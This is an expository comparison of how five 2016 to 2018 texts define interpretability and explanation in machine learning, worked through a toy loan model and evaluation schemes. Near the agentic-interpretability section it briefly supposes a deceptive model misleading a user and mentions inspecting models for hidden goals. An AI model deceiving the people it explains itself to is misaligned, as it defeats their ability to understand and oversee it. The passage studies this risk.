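# Definitions of explanation and explainability in AI: Doshi-Velez and Kim, Lipton, Gilpin et al., Montavon et al. and Miller compared

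## The five texts, the basic terms and a small example

In machine learning, interpretability and explainability describe how well people can understand what a model does and why it gives its outputs. An explanation is something that helps a person gain that understanding. Researchers often use these three terms but disagree about what they mean. Some treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms, while others define them separately. Some call a set of numbers that a program computes an explanation, while others reserve the word for an answer that one party gives to another. Five texts written between 2016 and 2018 give definitions, or reasons to doubt them, that researchers still quote. The texts conflict at several points.

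### Models, features and black boxes

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Programmers choose the general form of the function, and a training algorithm sets its internal numbers, called parameters. The algorithm uses a large collection of past cases, each an input with its correct output, and adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs come close to the correct ones. The trained model can then produce outputs for new inputs. Researchers call these outputs predictions even when they have nothing to do with the future. The probability that a scan shows a tumour is a prediction, and so is the label "horse" for a photograph. A separate decision rule then turns the prediction into an action, as when a spam filter discards every message whose predicted probability of being spam exceeds a threshold.

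Features are the pieces of information that make up an input, such as the brightness values of the pixels in a photograph or the facts about a borrower in a credit model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, lists some that the American credit-scoring company FICO uses: the average age of a person's accounts, the number of accounts in good standing, the number of late payments, and the debt ratio. FICO feeds them into a logistic regression, a model that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Anyone with the weights can see which features raise or lower the score, and FICO gave interpretability as a reason for choosing this kind of model.

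Other models are far larger. A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple operation to the result. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number unchanged. No single step is hard to follow, but there are a great many of them. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular network for classifying images, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations for a single picture.

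Such a network is the standard example of a black box. *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), a KDnuggets blog post in which Lipton tried out an early form of his ideas, describes the popular view that people can supply an input and observe the output but cannot reason about what happened in between. Even a model simple enough to fit on an index card is a black box to everyone outside the company if the company keeps it secret.

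Researchers can replace a black box with a simpler model, or they can keep it and, after training, produce information about how it behaves. They call this information a post-hoc explanation. For example, a second program may write a sentence to accompany each prediction, or a heatmap may colour the pixels of an image according to how much each one mattered to the output. Lipton also mentions explanation by example, such as telling a doctor that the model classed a tumour as malignant because it closely resembles certain other tumours.

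### Why researchers began to ask for explanations

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy. They hold some cases back from training and count how often the model's predictions for them are correct. Around 2016, a growing number of researchers argued that high accuracy left important questions open.

Lipton takes an example about safety from a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, which describes a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death. The model assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them had died. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given those patients less of the care that had kept them alive. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural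 networks*, recount a case from image recognition. Two models recognised horses with similar accuracy, but an analysis of the pixels behind their predictions showed that one depended mostly on a copyright tag that happened to appear on many of the horse photographs. Without the tags, its accuracy would have dropped considerably.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to fairness or trust. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 2016 investigation by Julia Angwin and colleagues into COMPAS, a widely used tool for assessing criminal risk, which found its predictions unreliable and racially biased. Lipton considers models that forecast crime rates to help police forces decide where to send officers. People may trust such a model to forecast accurately but not to allow for racial bias in its training data. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that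 engineers may be unable to list every test that a semi-autonomous car ought to pass, or every hidden factor that might make a credit-scoring system discriminate. When nobody can turn a requirement into something to measure, a popular fallback is to ask for the system's reasoning and check whether it is sound.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 to take effect in 2018, made explanation a more urgent topic. A paper by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman discussed the regulation in terms of a "right to explanation". Doshi-Velez and Kim expected it to require explanations from algorithms that significantly affect the people they are applied to. Lipton was more cautious, and thought it an open question what form such an explanation might take and how anyone could prove it was correct and not merely soothing.

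The Court of Justice of the European Union gave a partial answer years later, in a dispute over credit. According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (27 February 2025), an Austrian mobile telephone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was in fact good. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation from which she could understand which of her personal data had been used in the decision and how. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be appropriate, but said that merely handing over an algorithm would not be concise or intelligible enough. The judgment makes the right to an explanation considerably more definite, though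 it leaves much room for disagreement about what a sufficient explanation contains.

### Authors, dates and wordings

The earliest of the five texts is a critical essay that Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, wrote for a workshop on human interpretability at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning. It examines what other researchers had meant by "interpretability" and reports no experiments. The revised version, Lipton (2018), appeared in October 2018 in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*.

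Three more followed in 2017. In February, Doshi-Velez and Kim released a position paper that defines interpretability in one sentence and mostly discusses how researchers should test for it. Montavon and colleagues wrote a tutorial on techniques for interpreting neural networks, following one given that year at the signal-processing conference ICASSP. The journal *Digital Signal Processing* published it online in October and in print in 2018. Miller's *Explanation in artificial intelligence* reviews what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists have learned about how people explain things to one another. It circulated from 2017 but was not published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* until 2019, so citations give either year.

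The last text is a survey that Gilpin and five colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote for a data science conference in Turin in 2018. It classifies existing methods for explaining models, mainly deep neural networks.

The later texts draw on the earlier ones. Miller adopts Lipton's view that explanation is post-hoc interpretability, and takes a definition of interpretability from Biran and Cotton. Gilpin and colleagues quote Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability but say that their own subject is explainability.

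| Text | Word | Key wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Interpretability | "not a monolithic concept"; it covers transparency ("how does the model work?") and post-hoc explanations ("what else can the model tell me?") |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Interpretability | "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human" |
| Montavon and colleagues | Interpretation | "the mapping of an abstract concept", such as a class the model predicts, into something "the human can make sense of" |
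| | Explanation | "the collection of features of the interpretable domain" that contributed to the decision on one particular example |
| Miller | Explanation | "an answer to a why-question" |
| | Interpretability | "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision" (from Biran and Cotton) |
| Gilpin and colleagues | Interpretability, as a goal of explanation | "describe the internals of a system in a way that is understandable" to people |
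| | Completeness, as a goal of explanation | "describe the operation of a system in an accurate way" |

Researchers still quote these definitions. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025), for instance, quotes Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition alongside two rival ones, then discusses what sort of definition would suit science.

### A refused loan

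A very small case makes it easier to compare the definitions. Suppose that a lender gives every applicant two scores, an income score x1 and a savings score x2, each a whole number from 0 to 4. The lender takes the larger of the two,

f(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2),

and approves the loan if f equals 4. There are 25 possible pairs of scores. Nine of them contain at least one 4 and lead to approval, and the other sixteen lead to refusal. One applicant has an income score of 3 and a savings score of 2. For her f is 3, and the lender turns her down.

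The rule fits into a sentence: approve the loan if either score is 4, and otherwise refuse it. It also fits into a neural network. Montavon and colleagues build the function max(x1, x2) from ReLU neurons, with no loan in mind, in order to compare methods of computing explanations. Their network has three neurons in its first layer, here called a, b and c:

a = max(0, x1 − x2)

b = max(0, x2 − x1)

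c = max(0, x1 + x2)

A last neuron combines them into the output:

f = max(0, 0.5 · a + 0.5 · b + 0.5 · c)

The network works because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. Neuron a outputs the amount by which income exceeds savings, or zero if it does not. Neuron b does the same for savings over income, and c adds the two scores. The last neuron adds half of each output. For the applicant with scores 3 and 2, the first layer gives 1, 0 and 5, and the last neuron gives 0.5 + 0 + 2.5 = 3. The sentence and the network agree on all 25 pairs of scores, so no applicant could tell from the lender's decisions which one it used.

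The applicant asks for an explanation. In the magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton says that someone in her position might want one to strengthen her next application, or to contest the decision if it rests on a flawed premise. The lender could tell her the rule. It could print out the network with all its weights, which would be exact but of little use to most applicants. It could say that the result came from her income score of 3, or that she would have received the loan with a score of 4 for either income or savings. Her question may also be narrower. If her neighbour got a loan with an income score of 1 and a savings score of 4, she may want to know why he succeeded on a lower income than hers.

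These replies are all true, but they contain different information, including about her savings. With an income score of 3, any savings score from 0 to 3 produces the same f and the same refusal, which suggests that savings played no part. But a savings score of 4 would have got her the loan, and the savings score enters every neuron in the network's first layer. If her savings score had been 1 instead of 2, those neurons would have given 2, 0 and 4, and the final output would still have been 3. An explanation of the refusal could mention her savings or leave them out, and we can't tell from the rule or the network which would be right.

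## Interpretability as presentation in understandable terms: Doshi-Velez and Kim

Doshi-Velez and Kim adapted their definition from Merriam-Webster (accessed 7 February 2017), which defines "interpret" as to explain or to present in understandable terms. They define interpretability as the ability to do either of these things "to a human", which adds an audience to the dictionary's wording.

The words "to a human" make interpretability depend on the reader. A printout of the lender's network, with its four neurons and nine weights, may be understandable to an engineer but not to most loan applicants. Doshi-Velez and Kim do not specify which human they mean, though they later list the user's expertise among the factors that may affect what makes a good explanation.

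The definition also depends on the word "explain", and Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". They mention philosophers who treat explanations as logical proofs and others who treat them as accounts of a mechanism, but they do not choose between these views. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2017), a conference tutorial based on the paper, shortened the definition to "the process of giving explanations" to humans. This version omits the alternative of presenting something in understandable terms, so it depends entirely on the undefined word.

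### Lombrozo's remark about currency

At this point in the paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim quote the psychologist Tania Lombrozo as calling explanations "the currency in which we exchanged beliefs". The past tense is a copying error. Lombrozo wrote "exchange beliefs" in *The structure and function of explanations* (2006), a review of psychological research. The phrase comes from the opening paragraph, where she gives reasons to study explanation: children, adults and scientists all ask why, and explanations are central to our sense of understanding. A few lines later she lists "what constitutes an explanation" among the questions that psychologists were only beginning to address, so she is unlikely to have meant the phrase as a definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim repeat her list of open questions, which suggests that they probably did not take it as a definition either.

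Some later writers did. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, write that Doshi-Velez and Kim "provide a definition of explanation" and then give the currency phrase. Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, list the phrase among several definitions and think it stresses a need for "high fidelity", by which they mean gaining the recipient's trust. They cite Lombrozo directly but keep the word "exchanged", so they may well have copied the phrase from Doshi-Velez and Kim.

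As a definition, the phrase would exclude much of what Lombrozo's own article covers. An exchange takes two parties, but she reviews explanation within one person's reasoning and expressly sets aside its communicative side. Much of her evidence concerns people who explain things to themselves and so pass no belief to anyone else. In one study, schoolchildren who practised equations were more likely to solve a new type of problem if the researchers had prompted them to explain the practice material to themselves. The definition would also be too broad, since a notice of a bank's opening hours passes on a belief without explaining anything.

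It would not require the belief to be true. Suppose the lender told the applicant that it had refused her because of her age, and she accepted this. The lender would have passed a belief to her, although the model has no feature for age. Lombrozo warns that explanations generated from false beliefs "can perpetuate inaccuracy". She also reports experiments in which people judged a claim more probable after having to explain why it might be true. Any requirement of fidelity would need a basis other than her remark.

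### The argument from incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim have more to say about why anyone needs interpretability. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- People cannot fully formalise some of the goals they have for a system, such as safety or fairness.
- Developers cannot fully optimise or test a system for a goal that nobody has fully formalised.
- People who can inspect the system's reasoning can judge whether it is sound with respect to such a goal.

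Doshi-Velez and Kim conclude that interpretability is needed when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. A scientist, for example, wants knowledge, which nobody can write down as a target for an algorithm. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. Lipton also discusses this kind of mismatch between formal and real objectives.

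Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be measured. When engineers combine several measurements to estimate where a missile is, they can calculate how uncertain the estimate is. They can also calculate the uncertainty that comes from a small data set. Incompleteness means that something relevant is missing from the problem itself, which produces a bias whose size nobody can calculate. In the tutorial, Kim and Doshi-Velez call incompleteness "underspecification" and point out that more data or a cleverer algorithm will not help.

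The argument implies that some systems need no explanation, and Doshi-Velez and Kim name ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. In such cases, either unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or people have studied the problem and validated the system well enough to trust it. According to the tutorial, developers may also not want interpretability where it would help people to game a system. Collision avoidance is an awkward example, because Doshi-Velez and Kim also argue that developers can almost never test a complex system completely, which presumably applies to aircraft too. The exemption must therefore depend on validation that is sufficient but incomplete, and they offer no way to tell when it is sufficient.

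The premise that some goals resist formalisation is plausible, but the list of such goals can shrink. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that researchers have formalised versions of fairness and privacy and made rapid progress with them without needing interpretability. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, describe credit models whose designers can guarantee that a higher income will raise the score. The lender's rule has a weaker version of this property, since a higher income score can never lower f. An applicant can rely on that without an explanation of her own case. Still, a formal definition of fairness may leave out part of what people meant by the word, and then the problem remains incomplete.

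It also seems right that nobody can fully test for a goal that is only partly formalised, but partial tests can still be valuable. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, give the example of a loan system that approves more men than women when other factors are equal. Statistics can expose this. Some kinds of discrimination show up only in aggregate, so an inspector who read explanations one at a time might never notice them. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021) made a similar point about many small disparities in loan decisions. But whoever monitors a system generally has to decide in advance which data to collect, and may overlook a relevant group.

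The evidence on whether inspection reveals the gaps is mixed. The pneumonia model supports the premise, because a doctor who sees that asthma lowers the predicted risk can tell that something is wrong even though nobody has written a rule against it. In their 2021 article, Kim and Doshi-Velez imagine a similar case, in which a user checks a model that detects cash machines and finds the highlighted pixels on a person standing in front of one. But they also describe a 2018 study in which Julius Adebayo, Kim and others found that many methods of drawing heatmaps produced similar pictures for a trained network and for one that made random predictions. Researchers had missed this partly because the heatmaps showed what they expected to see.

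The premise also requires people to recognise violations of a standard that they cannot state. Doshi-Velez and Kim worry that researchers judge interpretability by a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", yet their own argument relies on people judging safety and fairness in much the same way. People can sometimes do this, as in the asthma case. But if whoever calculated the income scores had left out part-time earnings, an inspector could read the lender's whole rule and find nothing wrong, because the fault would be in the inputs. The argument therefore gives good reason to want explanations when a problem is incomplete, but not to expect them to be enough. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way to make the effects of this incompleteness visible.

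### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose measuring how well explanations work instead of giving a formal definition. They distinguish three levels of evaluation, which differ in cost and in how closely they resemble real use.

Application-grounded evaluation takes place within a real application. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, the experimenters ask doctors to make diagnoses with it and measure how well they do. The experimenters should also compare the system's explanations with explanations people produce for the same task. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence, but experts' time is expensive.

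Human-grounded evaluation keeps real people and simplifies the task, so that lay volunteers can take part. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three experiments:

- **Binary forced choice:** a person sees two explanations and picks the better one.
- **Forward simulation:** a person receives an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.
- **Counterfactual simulation:** a person receives an explanation, an input and an output, and has to say what must change for the model to produce a different, desired output.

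Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers choose a measurable property as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as the number of features it mentions, and compare methods by that property. For example, *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) treats each property as a function that takes an explanation and returns a number. Its complexity function measures how much information the explanation contains, and its robustness function measures how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation may do well on one property and badly on another.

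Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend proxies mainly where experiments with people have already validated them. Kim's tutorial shows why with an exercise in which the audience follows a small decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, and claps or stomps according to the answer. The trees then grow until they fill the slide, and the audience has to guess which feature matters most and describe the overall logic. Many researchers regard decision trees as interpretable by nature, but it is hard to believe that a tree this large is interpretable.

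Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation cognitive chunks. A chunk can be a raw feature, a prototype (a typical example), or a derived feature such as "neurological disorder", which stands for a collection of diseases. They suspect that the usefulness of an explanation depends on the form and number of its chunks and on how they fit together. Counting the chunks may not be enough, because a prototype can hold far more information than a single feature.

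Doshi-Velez and Kim would like to settle such questions with data. They imagine a matrix with a row for every real-world task and a column for every method. Each entry records how well the method worked for the task. An algorithm could then look for hidden factors behind the results, much as a recommendation system does with people's tastes in films. They admit that the matrix would take a lot of work to build, since every entry requires an evaluation in a real application.

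### Testing explanations of the refused loan

Two of the lender's possible replies to the applicant are to state the full rule and to say only that the result came from her income score of 3. The two replies perform differently in these tests.

In a forward simulation, people who know the full rule can predict the decision for all 25 pairs of scores. People who hear only about income may guess that the lender approves applicants with an income score of 4 and refuses everyone else. They would be right about 21 pairs and wrong about the four in which savings is 4 and income is lower. That is only five more than somebody with no explanation would get right by predicting a refusal every time. The choice of cases also matters. If the experimenters tested only pairs with a savings score below 4, the two explanations would appear equally good.

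In a counterfactual simulation, the experimenters ask what would have to change for the applicant to get the loan. People who know the rule can answer that raising either score to 4 would work. People who hear only about income will probably suggest raising her income score to 4, which is correct, so they pass too unless the experimenters ask for every change that would work.

A functionally-grounded test can favour the less informative explanation. Islam and colleagues turned cognitive chunks into a formula for explainability, E:

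E = w1/Ni + w2/No + w3(1 − I)

Here Ni is the number of chunks in the input, No is the number in the explanation, and I measures, from 0 to 1, how much the chunks interact. Each of the three weights is one third by default. The loan model has two input chunks. If I stays the same, an explanation that mentions only income scores one sixth higher than one that mentions both features, even though it may mislead people about four pairs. The lender could also create a derived chunk, "the better of your two scores", and say that it approves anyone whose better score is 4. That explanation also has only one chunk, but it is accurate for all 25 pairs, so the number of chunks in an explanation does not show whether it is misleading.

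In an application-grounded test, experimenters could give real applicants different explanations and record how many obtained a loan at the next attempt. An applicant told only about her income might spend a year trying to earn more when she could have saved more instead. Doshi-Velez and Kim also imagine a collection of loan cases in which a system's outputs have to help a lawyer deal with discrimination. The lawyer would need to know about patterns across many applicants, and an explanation of those patterns might be of little use to any one applicant.

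### Whether the definition is circular

"Interpretable" and "understandable" are near-synonyms, and Doshi-Velez and Kim do not define "explain" independently, so their definition can look circular. Marcinkevičs and Vogt complain that it "clearly lacks mathematical rigour", although they also think an all-purpose definition may be infeasible or unnecessary.

Doshi-Velez and Kim could reply that they propose to derive "operational definitions" from data, which define a word by a procedure for measuring it. In *Why Interpretability* (2016), the abstract of an earlier talk, Doshi-Velez compares the wish for interpretability to a wish for "good predictions". Both wishes are reasonable but vague. Researchers made "good predictions" usable by turning it into concrete needs, such as high average performance on test cases, and she argues that they must do the same for interpretability.

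The reply is convincing for the simulation tests, because a person either predicts the model's output or does not, and nobody needs a prior definition of "explain" to score the answer. Islam and colleagues attribute to Kim a similar definition, that interpretability is the degree to which a human can "consistently predict the model's result". *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) formalizes a related idea. It represents the user as a function h and calls a model m interpretable for that user, under a translation τ, if translating the model's result into the user's terms always gives the same answer as translating the input and letting the user reason from it. Interpretability then comes in degrees. For the loan model, the two results agree on all 25 pairs if the user knows the rule, and on 21 if the user believes that only income counts. The paper adds that checking every case directly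 is intractable in general.

The reply is less convincing for application-grounded evaluation, because doctors who blindly follow an accurate model may make better diagnoses without understanding anything about it. Justifying the choice of one test over another also requires some idea of what explanations are for. Doshi-Velez and Kim would probably accept this, since they expect different applications to have different needs. But "interpretability" might then name several abilities that do not always occur together.

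Researchers still work around the missing definition. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes interpretability as a subjective concept without a formal definition, and instead measures the succinctness of the information a model uses to justify a prediction. This is a functionally-grounded proxy in Doshi-Velez and Kim's (2017) terms.

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, keep the simulation tests but give them to a language model instead of people. The language model reads a written description of a fitted model and answers 200 questions, including what the fitted model would predict for a given input and which input would produce a given output. They aim to build statistical tools that AI agents can interpret. This is not interpretability under the 2017 definition, which requires "a human". It could serve as a proxy if experiments showed that people and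 language models find the same descriptions easy to use. A language model can also succeed at forward simulation but fail at counterfactual simulation. In one example from the paper, it passed three tests on a simple linear equation but could not work out which input would produce a desired output, although the equation contained all the information it needed.

### Later definitions by the two authors

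In November 2017, nine months after the position paper, which left explanation undefined, Doshi-Velez and a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists defined it as a "human-interpretable description" of how a decision-maker took particular inputs and reached a particular conclusion. The two papers' definitions are circular when combined, because the first defines interpretability as the ability to explain and the second defines an explanation as an interpretable description.

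They avoid the circle by adding a requirement about content. An explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input determined or influenced the output. It can do so by answering at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or different-looking cases the same one?

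The lender could answer all three questions by telling the refused applicant that her income score was the main factor, that a savings score of 4 would have changed the decision, and that her neighbour had that score. It could do this without revealing the inside of its network. The group holds that explanation is distinct from transparency, and that an outsider can often get an explanation by varying the inputs and watching the output.

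The group also requires what it calls counterfactual faithfulness. If a lender tells an applicant that her income determined a refusal, she can reasonably expect to get the loan if her income rises. More formally, the explanation acts as a rule whose predictions must match the system's when the input changes slightly. Suppose the lender's explanation is that it approves people with an income score of 4. For an applicant with an income score of 3 and a savings score of 2, this rule gives the right answer for every change of up to one point in either score. It first fails when her savings score rises by two points. Whether the explanation is faithful therefore depends on which changes count as small, and the definition doesn't specify this.

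In later work, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) define a different kind of interpretability for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, a method pursues "agentic interpretability" if it proactively helps a person understand the model over a conversation of several turns. To do this, the model builds up a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, and the user gradually forms a better picture of the model. Kim and her colleagues compare the process to teaching.

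The human in the 2017 definition has become an active participant. Kim's tutorial described the purpose of interpretability as "knowing enough for your downstream tasks", but Kim and colleagues now value human understanding for its own sake, because they fear that people will fall behind increasingly capable models. Their proposal fits Lombrozo's remark about exchanging beliefs better than the original definition did, since information passes in both directions.

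Kim and colleagues keep much of the older evaluation scheme. They suggest testing whether a person can predict how the model will classify new examples, which is a form of forward simulation. Where this is impossible, they would measure success at a real task, such as whether a chess player's rating improves after lessons from a model. Functionally-grounded evaluation becomes difficult because the method can't run without the user's replies. Language models could stand in for users during development, though this would be less realistic.

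The approach depends on the model's cooperation. A deceptive model could mislead the person it is teaching, and even an honest one may be unable to explain its own behavior accurately. Kim and colleagues think methods that examine a model's internal workings may be better suited to high-stakes uses, such as checking for hidden goals. They also suggest combining the two approaches, so that researchers question a model while altering parts of its network and check its answers against what they observe.

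## Transparency and post-hoc interpretation: Lipton

Doshi-Velez and Kim gave interpretability one definition and expected different applications to need different tests. Lipton had argued the year before that the word covers several distinct ideas, and that researchers who call a model interpretable without saying which one they mean have not made a clear claim.

Lipton notes that many papers claim a model is interpretable, but few define the term. He sees two possible reasons. Either everyone agrees on a definition that nobody has written down, or the term is ill-defined, in which case claims about it may have a "quasi-scientific character". He concludes from a survey of the literature that the term is ill-defined, because papers give different and sometimes conflicting reasons for wanting interpretability and describe interpretable models in different ways.

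The disagreement in Lipton's survey supports this better than the missing definitions do, since scientists can use a word consistently for years before anyone defines it. Some of the researchers he cites call a model interpretable if a person can understand how it works, while others use the word for pictures or sentences that accompany the output of a model nobody can understand. His two options leave out a third possibility, that each paper uses the word precisely but in its own sense. Individual claims would then be sound, and only comparisons between papers would go wrong. Lipton's conclusion is close to this, since he goes on to separate the senses and define each one.

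### What people want from an interpretation

The usual scores for a model require only its predictions and the correct answers. Lipton infers that people who also ask for an interpretation must want something these scores leave out. His example is a hiring algorithm, which should pick productive employees but also act ethically and legally, and nobody can directly optimise ethics or legality. Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument from incompleteness is very similar. The inference isn't conclusive, because people may also ask for interpretations out of habit. Lipton warns that a demand for transparency may be a concession to institutional bias against new methods, and that models built to win doctors' trust in the short term could hold back improvements in health care.

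Lipton lists five things people hope to gain from interpretability, beginning with trust. If trust means confidence that a model will be accurate, a good accuracy score already provides it. Trust could also mean feeling at ease with a model, or being willing to hand over control to it. In that last sense, it matters which cases the model gets wrong. If it errs only where people err too, handing over control should not make results worse on average, but if it errs where people are usually right, someone should keep supervising it. Developers could check this by comparing the model's mistakes with people's, so trust of this kind may not require an interpretation.

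Researchers also hope to learn about causes from models. A model may reveal a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, but an unobserved factor could produce any such association. Interpreting the model can at best suggest a hypothesis to test experimentally.

Lipton uses the pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk to illustrate transferability, which is how well a model performs in situations unlike those it was trained on. Developers normally draw test cases at random from the same records as the training cases, so the low estimates for these patients would have looked accurate in testing and become wrong only when a hospital acted on them. To notice the danger in advance, a doctor would have needed to know both that asthma lowered the predicted risk and why, so the example concerns causality as much as transferability. Credit scores have a related weakness,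 because borrowers can alter the features on purpose. A person who asks for higher credit limits and spends the same as before improves their debt ratio without becoming more able to repay.

Some models exist mainly to inform a human decision-maker. Lipton compares this with a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, she can't combine the answer with what she already knows. Lipton's last heading is fair and ethical decision-making. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether decisions are fair or ethical. Lipton understood the new EU rules as requiring that people can contest automated decisions. An explanation would then have to make claims that someone could disprove, and there would have to be a way to change the decision afterwards.

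### Three kinds of transparency

For Lipton, transparency means some understanding of a model's mechanism. A person may understand the whole model, its parts, or the algorithm that trained it.

A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton's test is whether someone who has the input and the parameters could work through every calculation in a reasonable time. This fits the common view that a sparse linear model, in which most weights are zero, is more interpretable than a dense one with the same inputs. The test is ambiguous for decision trees, because a tree may have thousands of nodes while any one prediction passes through only a dozen. A person could then follow a single prediction without being able to take in the whole tree. What counts as a reasonable time is also subjective, though Lipton thinks that human limits confine the disagreement to several orders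 of magnitude.

Decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for every input, parameter and calculation. A node in a decision tree, for example, might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model with anonymous or heavily processed features fails this requirement even if its arithmetic is simple. Lipton adds that an intuitive reading can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy and immunodeficiency. Presumably the people most at risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated, so without those features vaccination appears to raise the risk.

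Algorithmic transparency concerns training. A linear model can be proven to reach a unique solution in training, even on unseen data, which is reassuring if the model has to retrain automatically. Lipton noted in 2016 that nobody could give such a guarantee for deep networks.

### Four forms of post-hoc interpretation

A post-hoc interpretation need not reveal how a model works. One of Lipton's examples of a text explanation comes from Samantha Krening and colleagues, who trained one program to choose actions and another to turn the first program's internal state into sentences about strategy. The second program learned to reproduce human players' explanations, so its sentences could sound right without describing what the first program did.

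Visualisation can give an idea of what a network has learned overall. Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues picked neurons and gradually altered an image to make those neurons respond more strongly. Dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the network had trained on many animal photographs.

A local explanation covers a single input and others close to it. Lipton's main example is a heatmap of the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output. Changing one pixel may produce a very different map. Explanation by example presents similar past cases, which a program can find by comparing the activity they produce in the network's inner layers. Doctors similarly cite case studies to support a treatment.

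Lipton argues that people are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense. Nobody can step through the workings of a brain, and people may decide by one process and explain by another. Critics who say that a human official can explain a decision and a neural network cannot are therefore comparing the official's stated reasons with the network's mechanism. Anyone can check the steps of a clerk who applies the one-sentence loan rule, but that transparency belongs to the rule, and many human judgements follow no written rule. Post-hoc methods can likewise explain opaque models without reducing their accuracy, although Lipton warns that the results may mislead.

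### Whether linear models are more interpretable

Lipton uses these distinctions against the popular claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks:

- The claim is true or false only relative to a particular notion of interpretability.
- Linear models do have more algorithmic transparency.
- A linear model with enough features has less simulatability than a compact network.
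- Linear models often have to use heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of deep networks, and then they lose decomposability. Deep networks can use raw or lightly processed features, which are easier to understand.
- Deep networks have an advantage in some kinds of post-hoc interpretation, because they learn rich internal representations that people can visualise, put into words or use to group similar cases.

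Linear models are therefore not more interpretable in every sense. The point about simulatability is correct, but it relies on comparing a very large linear model with a small network. If both use the same features, the linear model has one weight for each, and the network has at least as many in its first layer alone. A developer choosing between them will nearly always find the linear model easier to step through.

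Lipton's point about engineered features depends on how the models perform, and he supports it with one study of clinical records that he wrote with David Kale and Randall Wetzel. The loan rule shows why a linear model may need such features. Suppose a linear model gives the income and savings scores weights w1 and w2 and approves everyone whose total reaches a threshold t. To match the lender, it has to approve applicants with scores of 4 and 0 and applicants with scores of 0 and 4, so 4·w1 ≥ t and 4·w2 ≥ t. Adding these and halving the result gives 2·w1 + 2·w2 ≥ t. The model would then also approve an applicant with two scores of 2, whom the lender refuses, so no linear model can reproduce the lender's decisions from the two scores alone. A linear model could do so with an engineered feature, the larger of the two scores, but that feature is intuitive, so engineering features does not always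 make a model less decomposable.

This step has a further gap, because Lipton's definition of decomposability covers every parameter and calculation as well as the inputs. A network that reads meaningful features but passes them through millions of unexplained neurons therefore isn't decomposable either. His conclusion still holds, because it needs only one sense in which linear models have no advantage. He also grants that linear models have a better record in studying the natural world, though he knows of no theoretical reason why they must.

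### The loan rule as a sentence and as a network

The lender's sentence and its four-neuron network give the same decision for all 25 pairs of scores. Both are simulatable, since the sentence requires two comparisons and an applicant with a pencil might work through the network in a minute or two. They differ more in decomposability. Each neuron in the network's first layer has a plain description, such as "the total of the two scores" for c. But it isn't obvious why a lender would add up half of each neuron's output, and anyone who looked only at c might conclude that the total matters, even though the lender refuses an applicant with scores of 3 and 3 and approves one with scores of 4 and 0, whose total is lower. Algorithmic transparency does not apply, since nobody trained either version.

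The lender could also make the network much harder to follow without changing any decision. It could add pairs of neurons that compute the same quantity and give the two neurons in each pair weights of 1 and −1 in the last layer, so that they cancel out. With a million such pairs, nobody could work through the network by hand. Transparency is therefore a property of the implementation, not of the input-output function, and testing from outside cannot establish it. The function does limit how transparent an implementation can be, because some functions have no short implementation.

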